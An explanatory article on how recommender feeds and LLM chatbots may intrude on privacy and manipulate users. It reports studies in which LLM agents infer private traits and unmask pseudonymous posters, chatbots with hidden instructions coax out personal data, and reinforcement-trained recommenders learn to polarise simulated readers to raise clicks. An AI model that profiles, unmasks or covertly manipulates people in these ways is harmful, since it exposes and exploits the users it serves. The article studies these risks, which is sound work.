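# Privacy intrusion, personalised manipulation and political influence by recommender systems and large language models

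## What are high-reach AI systems, and what harm are they said to do?

Recommender systems and chatbots are probably the first forms of artificial intelligence that most people encounter. A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and also pick songs, films and advertisements. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Critics say both intrude on privacy, steer political opinion and harm the mental health of some users. Both also help people find information, company and advice, and researchers disagree about how much harm they do and to whom.

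*Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "high-reach AI" to AI systems "whose widespread use may generate significant risks for both individuals and societies". Its examples include social media feeds, search rankings, personalised advertising and generative AI, which includes chatbots.

Reach is an unusual ground for worrying about a technology. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, has a list of "high-risk" systems that goes by purpose. Software that screens job applicants is on the list because one wrong output can do one person serious damage, even if only a few hundred people ever apply. A feed that puts a slightly angrier post at the top of someone's screen has done next to nothing to that person. The worry is about the sum of such events over many people and many months. The European Parliament proposed adding the recommender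 systems of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but, as Söderlund and colleagues recount, the final law left them out. Its drafters came closer to the idea of reach in the separate rules for general-purpose models, where they wrote of a model's impact on the market "due to its reach". (Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU also have duties under another law, the Digital Services Act.)

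Meta counted an average of 3.64 billion people a day on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). That is more than two-fifths of humanity, but it overstates the audience for feeds, since WhatsApp and Messenger mostly carry private messages. Meta says more than 2 billion people use Facebook's own feed. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), up from 900 million in late February (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). Daily and weekly counts are not directly comparable, and neither measures how long people spent on the services.

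If a system with 1.2 billion users changes the mind of one user in a thousand on some question, it changes the minds of 1.2 million people, none of whom can know that the system made the difference. Söderlund and colleagues stress that individual users cannot see large-scale effects, so somebody with access to data on the whole population has to look for them. Reach multiplies the effect on each user, whether good or bad, and if that effect is zero, so is the total. Judging the harm therefore requires measuring the size and direction of the effect per person, and to do that one has to know what the systems do.

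### How a feed works

Facebook and X have both published accounts of their feeds, and the main steps are much the same.

The software first collects candidate posts. On Facebook, according to Meta, these are recent posts from the user's friends, pages they follow and groups they have joined, except those Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. Facebook adds recommended posts from strangers later, while X includes strangers' posts from the start. X (2026) describes a model that turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post in a worldwide pool, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

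The system then predicts how the user will respond to each post. Meta feeds thousands of signals into more than 100 prediction models. These signals include what the user has liked, how long the user spends reading comments and the phone's battery level. One model estimates how likely the user is to comment on a post, another how long the user will watch a video, and another whether the user would call the post "worth your time" in a survey. X uses a single transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies LLMs. It uses the user's past activity to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible responses to a post, from liking it to reporting it.

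The software then boils the predictions down to one number per post. In X's published formula,

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action)),

where P(action) is the predicted probability of a response and the weight is a number the company has chosen for it. Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Finally the software sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list, after marking down authors who would otherwise appear too often. Advertisements go in as well.

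The weights strongly affect how posts are ranked, and outsiders have not always known them. After X released its code in January 2026, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the weights seemed to be missing. X published them later. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis on a little-known website, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. In an invented example that counts only these two responses, a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a second post and a 3% chance of replying to it, so that post scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17. The second post ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it. The formula also gives replies the same weight whether they are delighted or furious.

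So a high score means that the user is likely to respond to a post, not that they will be glad to have seen it. The negative weights and Meta's surveys narrow the gap between the two but do not close it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study which found that X's feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. Companies have a commercial reason to tolerate the gap because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, time spent, engagement and return visits represent attention that they can sell to advertisers.

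### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot generates new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from existing posts.

It learns to do so in training. Developers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant, as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Developers address this in post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. They show the model examples of good replies, then have it produce many replies for people to rate. Because human ratings are slow and costly, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and then adjust the chatbot to make replies with high predicted ratings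 more likely. The predicted rating plays a role similar to the feed's score, and it too may not match what is good for the user.

The model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, so anything specific to the user reaches it as text. When someone sends a message, the software combines the company's standing instructions (which the user normally does not see), any notes stored from earlier conversations, the conversation so far, and the new message. Many chatbots add web search results. The model uses all this text to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

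Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers, because the text that precedes the question differs. This is personalisation, which means adapting output to an individual using data they gave or data inferred about them. A feed personalises by choosing among things other people made, while a chatbot can fit its argument, tone and examples to the person, often using facts they have just typed in.

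### From data to harm

In the usual account, such systems do harm in several steps. Suppose a woman searches for sleeping pills at two in the morning and lingers over posts about debt. A system uses these data to build a profile of her as anxious about money, which may be an explicit label or only a pattern of numbers inside a model. The system then shows her something that fits the profile, such as an advertisement for a high-interest loan or a political message about the cost of living. Finally, something about her changes, so that she takes the loan, votes differently or sleeps worse.

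The best-known version of this account is the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism. Söderlund and colleagues summarise Zuboff as arguing that large stores of behavioural data let companies predict what people will do and then influence it, by learning when, where and in what form a message most affects a given person. They add that other writers have contested the theory.

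Each link needs its own evidence. Showing that software can guess a woman's home city from her posts does not show that a message using the guess persuades her better than the message everyone else gets. Similarly, a chatbot that shifts people's opinions for an afternoon in an experiment may not change how anyone votes in an election. If three independent links each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%, so it is easy to put too much trust in a series of links that each sound likely.

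But harm does not require the whole chain. A false story shown to every user, or a chatbot that encourages a stranger's suicidal thoughts, can do damage without a profile. Harm can also occur at the start of the chain, even if nothing follows. Söderlund and colleagues take from the legal scholar Alan Westin a definition of privacy as, roughly, people's claim to determine for themselves what others learn about them. Under that definition, a system that works out someone's illness has already intruded, whether or not anyone acts on it. A finding that tailored messages work no better than general ones would therefore be reassuring about one link, but would not rule out harm from the others.

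### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Much of the dispute is about influence, which is not wrong in itself. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. A friend who persuades you to buy a smaller car by showing you the fuel bills has probably helped you.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. For example, an online shop gives customers a ten-minute countdown to claim a discount, but the countdown restarts whenever the page reloads. It provides no information about the goods and works by hurrying customers into buying before they compare prices.

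Exploiting a vulnerability means using a particular person's weakness or difficulty to get one's way. For example, a roofer might read the death notices and call on widows in the week after the funeral, because a pitch that works then might fail with the same woman a year later. Who is vulnerable changes over time, since most people are lonely, ill or short of money at some point. Söderlund and colleagues also cite work arguing that the influence of large platforms can make any user vulnerable to some degree.

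These notions are hard to apply to a ranking formula because they were developed for people, who have intentions, and a formula has none. For software, it seems more useful to ask how the influence works and whether it would still work if the person saw clearly what was happening. The fuel bills would still work, but the clock would not. This test is rough, and it helps little with several of the hardest cases, such as a chatbot that offers a lonely man real comfort and thereby keeps him talking until dawn.

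### Reading the evidence

Studies of these systems often reach different results. Söderlund and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies on whether YouTube's recommendations lead users towards problematic content. Fourteen found that they could, seven had mixed results and two found no such path. Some disagreements like this arise because researchers use different study designs to answer different questions.

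In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use a system or not, or to use one version rather than another. This makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. Such experiments give the best evidence of cause, but people in an experiment on a social network influence one another, as *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, points out. If half the users get a calmer feed and pass on fewer angry posts, their friends in the other half see fewer angry posts too. The gap between the groups then understates the effect of changing everyone's feed. Outside researchers also seldom get to run such experiments on real platforms, while the companies run them routinely and share few of the results.

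A correlation is weaker evidence than an experimental result. If teenagers who spend more time on Instagram are more often depressed, Instagram may be depressing them, depressed teenagers may be turning to their phones, or trouble at home may be causing both. Statistical adjustment helps only with causes that researchers have thought of and measured. However, correlational studies can follow millions of people over years of ordinary use, which few experiments do.

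An audit tests a system without studying its users. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create fake accounts with different habits, such as those of a conservative and a liberal, and record what the platform shows each one. This can establish that the platform treats the accounts differently, but not that the content would have changed anyone. Simulations use computer models for both the users and the recommender. They are inexpensive and repeatable, but Pappalardo and colleagues warn that they depend on strong assumptions.

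Studies report their results in several units. A percentage-point (pp) effect is the difference between the percentages in two groups. If 40% of one group vote and 42% of the other, the effect is 2 pp, which could also be reported as a relative increase of 5%. Researchers also use percentage points for average shifts on opinion scales that run from 0 to 100. An average shift of 2 points on such a scale might mean that everybody moved by 2, or that one person in twenty moved by 40 and the rest stayed put.

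Researchers compare results on different scales by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (s.d.), which measures how much people vary on the outcome. If feelings towards a political party have an s.d. of 25 points, a shift of 2.5 points is an effect of 0.1 s.d. This would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th.

An intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as researchers assigned them, whether or not participants did as asked. Suppose that researchers ask a thousand people to give up Facebook for a month, 800 do so, and the average well-being of the whole thousand ends up 0.08 s.d. above that of a comparison group that carried on as usual. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.08. If the request did nothing for the 200 who ignored it, the effect on those who quit was 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.10. Researchers can use the smaller figure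 to predict what a similar request would achieve elsewhere, while the larger one is closer to the effect of Facebook itself.

An average effect close to zero is easy to misread, because a system can have one and still harm many people. If a chatbot left 98% of its users unaffected and worsened the mood of the other 2% by a full standard deviation (s.d.), the average effect would be 0.02 s.d. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small by the usual statistical standard, so a study of ordinary size would most likely report no significant effect. In a service with 1.2 billion users, however, the 2% would be 24 million people. An average of zero can also result from a benefit to some users and an equal harm to others.

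A null result from a large study with a narrow margin of error is still useful, because it can rule out a big average effect when people allege one. Searching through the subgroups afterwards until one of them shows harm is unreliable, because at the usual 5% threshold about one subgroup in twenty will show a difference by luck alone. Studies are more trustworthy when the researchers name the people they expect to be at risk before looking at the data.

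## What can these systems find out about a person?

A nurse who posts on a forum under an invented name could lose privacy in several ways. The forum's software records what she reads and for how long. From that record, a program might infer that she is pregnant, which she has told nobody. Someone might discover that the account complaining about staffing on the wards is hers. If she tells a chatbot about her marriage, strangers might end up reading the conversation. The evidence differs between these cases. Companies describe much of their data collection themselves, so it needs little proof. Researchers have done more work on how well software can infer what a person did not disclose, link a pseudonym to a name, and draw out or expose confidences.

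### Traits from likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted personal traits from seemingly trivial data, the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers. The volunteers also answered questionnaires and psychological tests. The researchers reduced the table of who liked what to a smaller set of patterns, and fitted statistical models that predicted the answers from those patterns. The models distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, gay men from straight men in 88%, and African Americans from white Americans in 95%.

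These percentages describe an easier task than they seem to. When one gay man and one straight man were picked at random, the model gave the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. Picking gay men out of a whole population, where they are a small minority, would produce far more mistakes. Personality was harder to predict. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later review, gives correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and tested traits, and a correlation of 0.40 means that the two measures share only 16% of their variation. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar correlation for income, up to 0.43, using the likes and posts of 2,623 Americans. An advertiser choosing among millions of people can make money from predictions this weak, but they would be a poor basis for judging any one person.

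### What a stranger can read in a comment

Kosinski's method needed thousands of volunteers who had already revealed the trait it was used to predict. LLMs do not need these volunteers, because after training on much of the internet they already associate ways of talking with places, jobs and ages. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to do attribute inference, which means working out facts a person did not state.

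Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a complaint about a commute. The writer keeps getting stuck at a nasty intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right pulls over to the left first and waits there for the lights to change, which keeps the tram tracks clear. It is a Melbourne habit, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, duly answered Melbourne. The word "commute" helps too, since a tourist might meet a hook turn once, but someone who always gets stuck at the same one probably lives nearby. The comment names no place at all. (The researchers invented it, staying close to real comments that they could not print without exposing somebody.)

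To test how often language models can infer personal facts from people's comments, researchers took 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, from forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recorded up to eight facts about each person: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for hard cases, while the models got only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (98%) and least accurate for income (63%), with location at 86%. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took a 240th of the time.

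The 85% figure measures the model's agreement with careful human readers, since no Reddit user confirmed any of the answers. It also covers only the 1,066 facts those readers were reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible (eight for each of 520 people). Nobody knows how well the model would have guessed the rest. Staab and colleagues argue that investigators are slow and expensive, which used to protect people who were not worth the trouble of investigating. They do not claim that the model can infer more than a skilled investigator could.

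Later work was no longer limited to a fixed list of facts. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AutoProfiler, a set of four LLM agents, which are models that can carry out a series of steps as well as answer questions. The agents plan the search, fetch a user's posts, infer facts from them and check those facts for contradictions. On 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each, AutoProfiler produced about 86 facts per person, including illnesses, family troubles and money worries. The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts against the posts and agreed with every one that the system had rated as high confidence, though again no user confirmed them.

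Du and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 220 Twitter accounts whose owners' details are public, and between 86% and 90% of its inferences about the owners were correct. For the celebrities in the sample, GPT-4 also judged whether the inferences were correct. Each profile took half a minute and cost about 60 cents, whereas a person would need roughly an hour. Du and colleagues acknowledge that people who post little are at less risk.

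### What the adverts give away

Even people who post nothing see adverts that a platform has chosen partly from what it has inferred about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could infer users' traits from the adverts they were shown. They used 435,314 adverts seen by 891 Australian Facebook users between 2021 and 2023. The users had installed a browser plugin that recorded the adverts, and had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and then guessed six of the user's traits from all of their session summaries.

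The model identified the user's sex correctly 75% of the time and their age bracket, out of seven, 41% of the time. It was right about party preference, with five options, 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guesses in proportion to the national figures. For employment, it was right 62% of the time, barely better than the 57% achieved by assuming that everyone worked full-time. It identified the exact income bracket about 9% of the time, no better than the simplest guess, although its errors were smaller than those of random guesses.

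The comparison with national figures makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the volunteers were not representative of Australia's population. Always guessing the sex that is more common nationally was right for only 36% of them, so always guessing the other sex would have been right for 64% without looking at any adverts. The adverts do carry information, but rather less than the comparison suggests. When Chen and colleagues tested the model on single sessions of between 3 and 50 adverts, its accuracy on sex fell to 59%.

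### Putting a name to an account

A detailed but anonymous profile is usually linked to a named person by a combination of facts, each of which fits thousands of people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth are together enough to single out 87% of Americans. In the 2000s Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. But such attacks needed either structured data or a lot of manual investigation. Ordinary forum posts were not structured, and investigating them was not worth the effort.

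*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM agent could identify people from their online posts. The subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. It correctly named 226 of the 338, at a cost of $1 to $4 each.

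The agent found 67% of the people who could be found (its recall), and 90% of its answers were right (its precision). It named 25 wrong people. A false match may do more harm than a true one if an angry stranger mistakes someone for the author of a post.

For larger tests, the researchers dropped the web search and had LLMs match profiles within a fixed pool of candidates. They set the system to answer only above a confidence threshold at which 99% of its answers were right, and compared its recall with that of a method modelled on the Netflix attack.

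| Task Lermen and colleagues set | Candidates | Recall, LLM method | Recall, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a person on LinkedIn | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The film forums gave the system little information, because it could use only opinions about films, and roughly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At the looser standard of 90% precision, recall was 3% for those users and 48% for people who had mentioned ten or more films. In the LinkedIn task, also at 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

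All these people were easier to find than a typical anonymous poster. Those in the LinkedIn task had published the link themselves, so they had presumably not been careful, and the Reddit tests compared two parts of one person's account. Every person the system looked for was also in the pool. In real use many would not be, and this lowers precision:

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W).

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. Of those targets, the system identifies a share T correctly and matches a share F to the wrong person. W is how often it names somebody when the target is absent. Suppose a system has T = 50%, F = 0 and W = 1%. If every target is in the pool, every name it gives is right. If only one target in a hundred is there, it gives a correct name in 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of all cases and a false one in 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so about two names in three are wrong. An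 attacker can reduce false matches by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues calculate that one version of their system could keep 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of the targets who had one.

Identification rates are lower and less certain for people who really were anonymous. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published 1,250 redacted interviews about how people use AI at work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists in that collection and judged that it had correctly named nine. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covers all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. That is a minimum, since nobody outside Anthropic has the list of names to check other possible matches against.

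To get round the missing list, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had web pages. The best models identified about 48% of these people. Three models that could not search the web identified between 15% and 28% from their training alone. The identification rate therefore ranges from a few per cent to about half, depending mostly on how much public information there is about the person.

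An agent may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless-sounding analysis tasks on pairs of documents, one anonymous and one with names, that shared some clues. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous document to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers had planted the clues, so this result doesn't show how often it would happen in an office. They also gave an agent 40 real search histories released by the internet company AOL in 2006, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The researchers could confirm the agent's identification in ten cases. Identifying the person behind a search history also reveals who made its searches about illness, debt and divorce.

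### Do people see it coming?

People often fail to notice which remarks reveal personal facts, which makes those remarks hard to leave out. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults short texts from which an LLM could infer one of eight personal facts, and asked which facts they thought it could infer. Each participant judged four texts. On average, they spotted the fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did fairly well on location and relationship status, but only 21% noticed when a text revealed the writer's occupation. They also saw risks that were not there, so complacency alone does not explain their mistakes.

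The participants then tried to rewrite each text so that it no longer revealed the fact. Only 28% of their rewrites stopped an LLM from inferring it, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites under the same instructions. Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in. One text began "MBA felt right" and then mentioned career and personal benefits. One participant deleted the word about careers, which didn't hide the fact, while another succeeded by changing "MBA" to "my degree".

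The texts were artificial and concerned somebody else, and people may take more care over their own lives. On the other hand, the participants knew that they were looking for a leak, and someone chatting about a commute does not. Even after learning what the model could infer, 28% said they were not at all concerned about any of their four texts. (How well software can do this hiding for people is a question about safeguards.)

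### What people tell a chatbot

Much of this inference is unnecessary with chatbots, because users state the facts outright. Their privacy then depends on who keeps the conversation and who else can access it.

AI companies' terms have let them keep and use many of their users' chats. Under the consumer terms it introduced in August 2025, Anthropic could train on users' chats unless they declined. It kept chats for up to five years if the user agreed to training, and for 30 days otherwise. Google told Gemini users that year that human reviewers read some conversations, and that it kept those for up to three years even if the user deleted them. OpenAI also trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out, and since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations when answering. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but for several months in 2025 it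 had to keep them under an American court's order in a copyright case. Companies often revise these terms, and business customers usually get terms that restrict the company more.

Outsiders can obtain chats too. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined what the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health and legal questions, sent to other companies' tracking software. Shops and newspapers use the same kind of software to measure visits and sell advertising. In normal operation, without any break-in, 21 sites sent trackers the titles of conversations, and nine sent the user's exact words. Many also sent email addresses, which would let a tracking company attach a name to the topic.

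Accidents can also expose people's chats. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files from 302.ai, an AI platform, open to anyone online. They included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), although nobody has confirmed that a criminal took them. The same month OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's website that could have let an attacker read the private chats of anyone who opened a certain kind of shared link. The researchers who reported the flaw had tested it only on their own test accounts, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). Neither case establishes that anyone was harmed. Employers and courts can also obtain conversations, through workplace software and legal proceedings.

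A chatbot could also try to get users to reveal personal information. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a friendly conversation partner, with a hidden instruction to discover the user's location, age and sex. For ethical reasons, they tested it on other copies of GPT-4 instead of people. These copies played 20 invented characters and were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59% of the time. A model playing a person may reveal more or less than a real person would, so the experiment mainly showed that such a chatbot was simple to build.

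Xiao Zhan and colleagues published a randomised trial with 502 human participants in 2025. Chatbots instructed to collect personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones did. The most effective chatbots were sociable. They offered sympathy and seemed to share something in return, and they did not make participants much more suspicious. We cannot tell from either experiment whether any company runs a chatbot like this.

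### Is it an intrusion if the text was public?

The commuter in Melbourne posted the comment on a public forum, and a reader who works out the city from it has not obviously done anything wrong. If privacy is control over what others learn about us, as Westin held, the inference might be an intrusion, but so might every shrewd guess about a neighbour.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a finer test, which she calls contextual integrity. A flow of information is proper when it respects the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. To apply the test, one asks who is passing on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about her depression expects the doctor to inform a specialist. The doctor would violate the norms of that setting by telling the patient's employer, even though she disclosed her depression freely.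 Nissenbaum considers "public" and "private" too crude for such cases, because people have expectations even about what they say in the street.

So other drivers break no norm when they read the comment and guess the city. But if a company collects ten years of the same person's comments, infers an income and an illness from them, and sells the result to an insurer, then the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared have all changed.

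One objection is that no information has flowed, because the company inferred the illness from text that the writer chose to make public. A right to stop others drawing conclusions would be strange and rather oppressive. Journalists draw conclusions from public posts, and so do people trying to unmask an anonymous harasser. The objection seems correct about the inference itself, but it is less convincing about selling the inference, because a company that tells the insurer about the illness has certainly passed on a fact about the writer. Lermen and colleagues add that people who post under pseudonyms have relied on the effort needed to identify them, and that this effort has fallen sharply. An acceptable inference does not become wrong because it is easier to make, but many people posted on an assumption that no longer holds.

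Another objection is that the theory depends on existing norms, and forums have few settled norms, chatbots even fewer. If profiling becomes normal, people will come to expect it, and the theory might then seem to permit it. Nissenbaum replies that established norms are only presumed to be right, and that one must still ask whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. For a support forum, those purposes would include letting people speak frankly. This is a reasonable answer, but the hard part remains, which is making a moral argument about what the setting is for.

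The nurse's chatbot shows how hard that part can be. Suppose it works out from her questions about nausea and folic acid that she is pregnant, and leaves soft cheese out of the recipes it suggests. She never told it she was pregnant, but the information has stayed with the chatbot and helped with what she came for, and many users would be grateful. She would have more reason to object if the chatbot used the same guess to choose an advertisement for prams.

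## Why might a system trained on clicks or ratings exploit its users' weaknesses?

A recommender or chatbot could come to exploit the nurse's pregnancy without anyone having decided that it should. An advertiser who guesses that she is pregnant and sends her adverts for prams, by contrast, has made a decision that she can ask somebody to defend. The developers of a recommender or chatbot choose a measure to raise, such as clicks or favourable ratings, and training adjusts the system in whatever way raises it. If taking advantage of tired, lonely or credulous people brings in more clicks, training may well produce a system that does so, even though no line of its code mentions such people.

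### What clicks leave out

Clicks and ratings are proxies for something that is hard to measure, such as whether people are glad they saw a post. A feed scores each post with a weighted sum of the user's predicted responses. The score reflects whether users would, on reflection, want to have responded that way only to the extent that some response, such as reporting the post, reveals it.

Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling clicks on 20% of the posts he sees about betting and 8% of those about birdwatching, his hobby. A system that ranks posts only by clicks will score the betting posts higher and show him more of them. If asked, he would say he wanted the birdwatching posts, but his clicks alone don't show that betting is a weakness rather than an interest he enjoys.

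For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter ranked tweets based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

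Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets (by 0.06 s.d.), but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18 s.d.). The political tweets the algorithm picked expressed far more anger (0.75 s.d.) and left readers angrier (0.37 s.d.). Across all tweets, its picks made readers a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so it seems to have favoured tweets that provoke strong feelings of any kind.

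This is moderate evidence of a gap between what keeps people on the site and what they prefer. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, yet they only slightly preferred what it showed them, and for political posts they preferred no ranking. The evidence does not establish that such feeds mostly show people things they dislike. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and X has since changed its ranking.

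Survey answers are also only a proxy for what people value, since someone may not want to see news of a war and still be glad to have seen it. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, the resulting feed was less angry and less hostile, but almost all the hostility removed had been aimed at the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained.

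### The next response or all the later ones

The feed in the gambling example exploits a weakness that the man already has. A more ambitious system might give him a new one. Whether training rewards that depends on how far ahead it counts. Let r₁ be the value of the user's next response, r₂ that of the one after, and so on. Two possible objectives are

Next response: maximise the expected value of r₁.

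Long run: maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later responses count.

In an invented example, a woman clicks on 30% of gardening posts and, at first, 10% of posts about political quarrels. Each quarrel she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next by 10 percentage points, up to a limit of 60%. A system trained on her next response always shows her gardening, because 0.30 is more than 0.10, and twenty gardening posts bring an average of 6 clicks. Twenty quarrels would bring an average of 10.5 (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5, then 0.6 for each of the other fifteen). A system trained on total clicks (with γ = 1) would therefore show her quarrels, even though they bring fewer clicks at first. The extra clicks come entirely from the change in her, so training on the total directly rewards changing her, while training on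 the next response does not.

Next-response systems can still do harm. If the woman had clicked on 35% of quarrels from the start, such a system would have shown them to her, and her appetite for them would have grown as a side effect. But not every change in taste is bad. The same calculation would favour a music service that accepted a few skipped tracks while a listener got used to jazz, since the objective does not distinguish an acquired taste from a compulsion.

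### Simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how training a system only on the next response can fail to keep it safe. In the paper's simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other stop varying in the next round, so a bad guess now makes a later prediction easier. Programs trained in the ordinary way, on the current error alone, almost never made this tradeoff.

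The researchers then trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. The programs often learned to make the bad guess, particularly when there were many copies. No individual program was trained to look ahead, but the selection favoured those that happened to make their own future easier. The researchers also tried this selection in a toy news recommender, where showing an article raised interest in its topic and users with other interests gradually left. It produced more accurate predictions sooner, but also faster and larger changes in what users liked. The simulation was built so that some change was certain, but selection increased it. A company that runs several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one that brings most people back is doing something similar by hand.

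Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explicitly trained a recommender to maximise long-run clicks. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a total reward. The recommender shows each simulated reader 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The researchers assumed that seeing right-wing articles makes this reader more likely to click on left-wing ones, based on evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own.

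The recommender learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing readers. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, though the reader seldom clicked on them. For the remaining half it showed left-wing articles to the reader, who had by then become more left-wing. It used the same strategy on right-wing readers, with left and right swapped. It showed centrist readers what centrists like, since it could not usefully shift their tastes.

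Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's interests. They also tried a crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best, and it got a similar number of clicks. They find this alarming because training kept settling on the polarising strategy even though a gentler one got about as many clicks. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because a company might be able to give up such strategies without losing many clicks.

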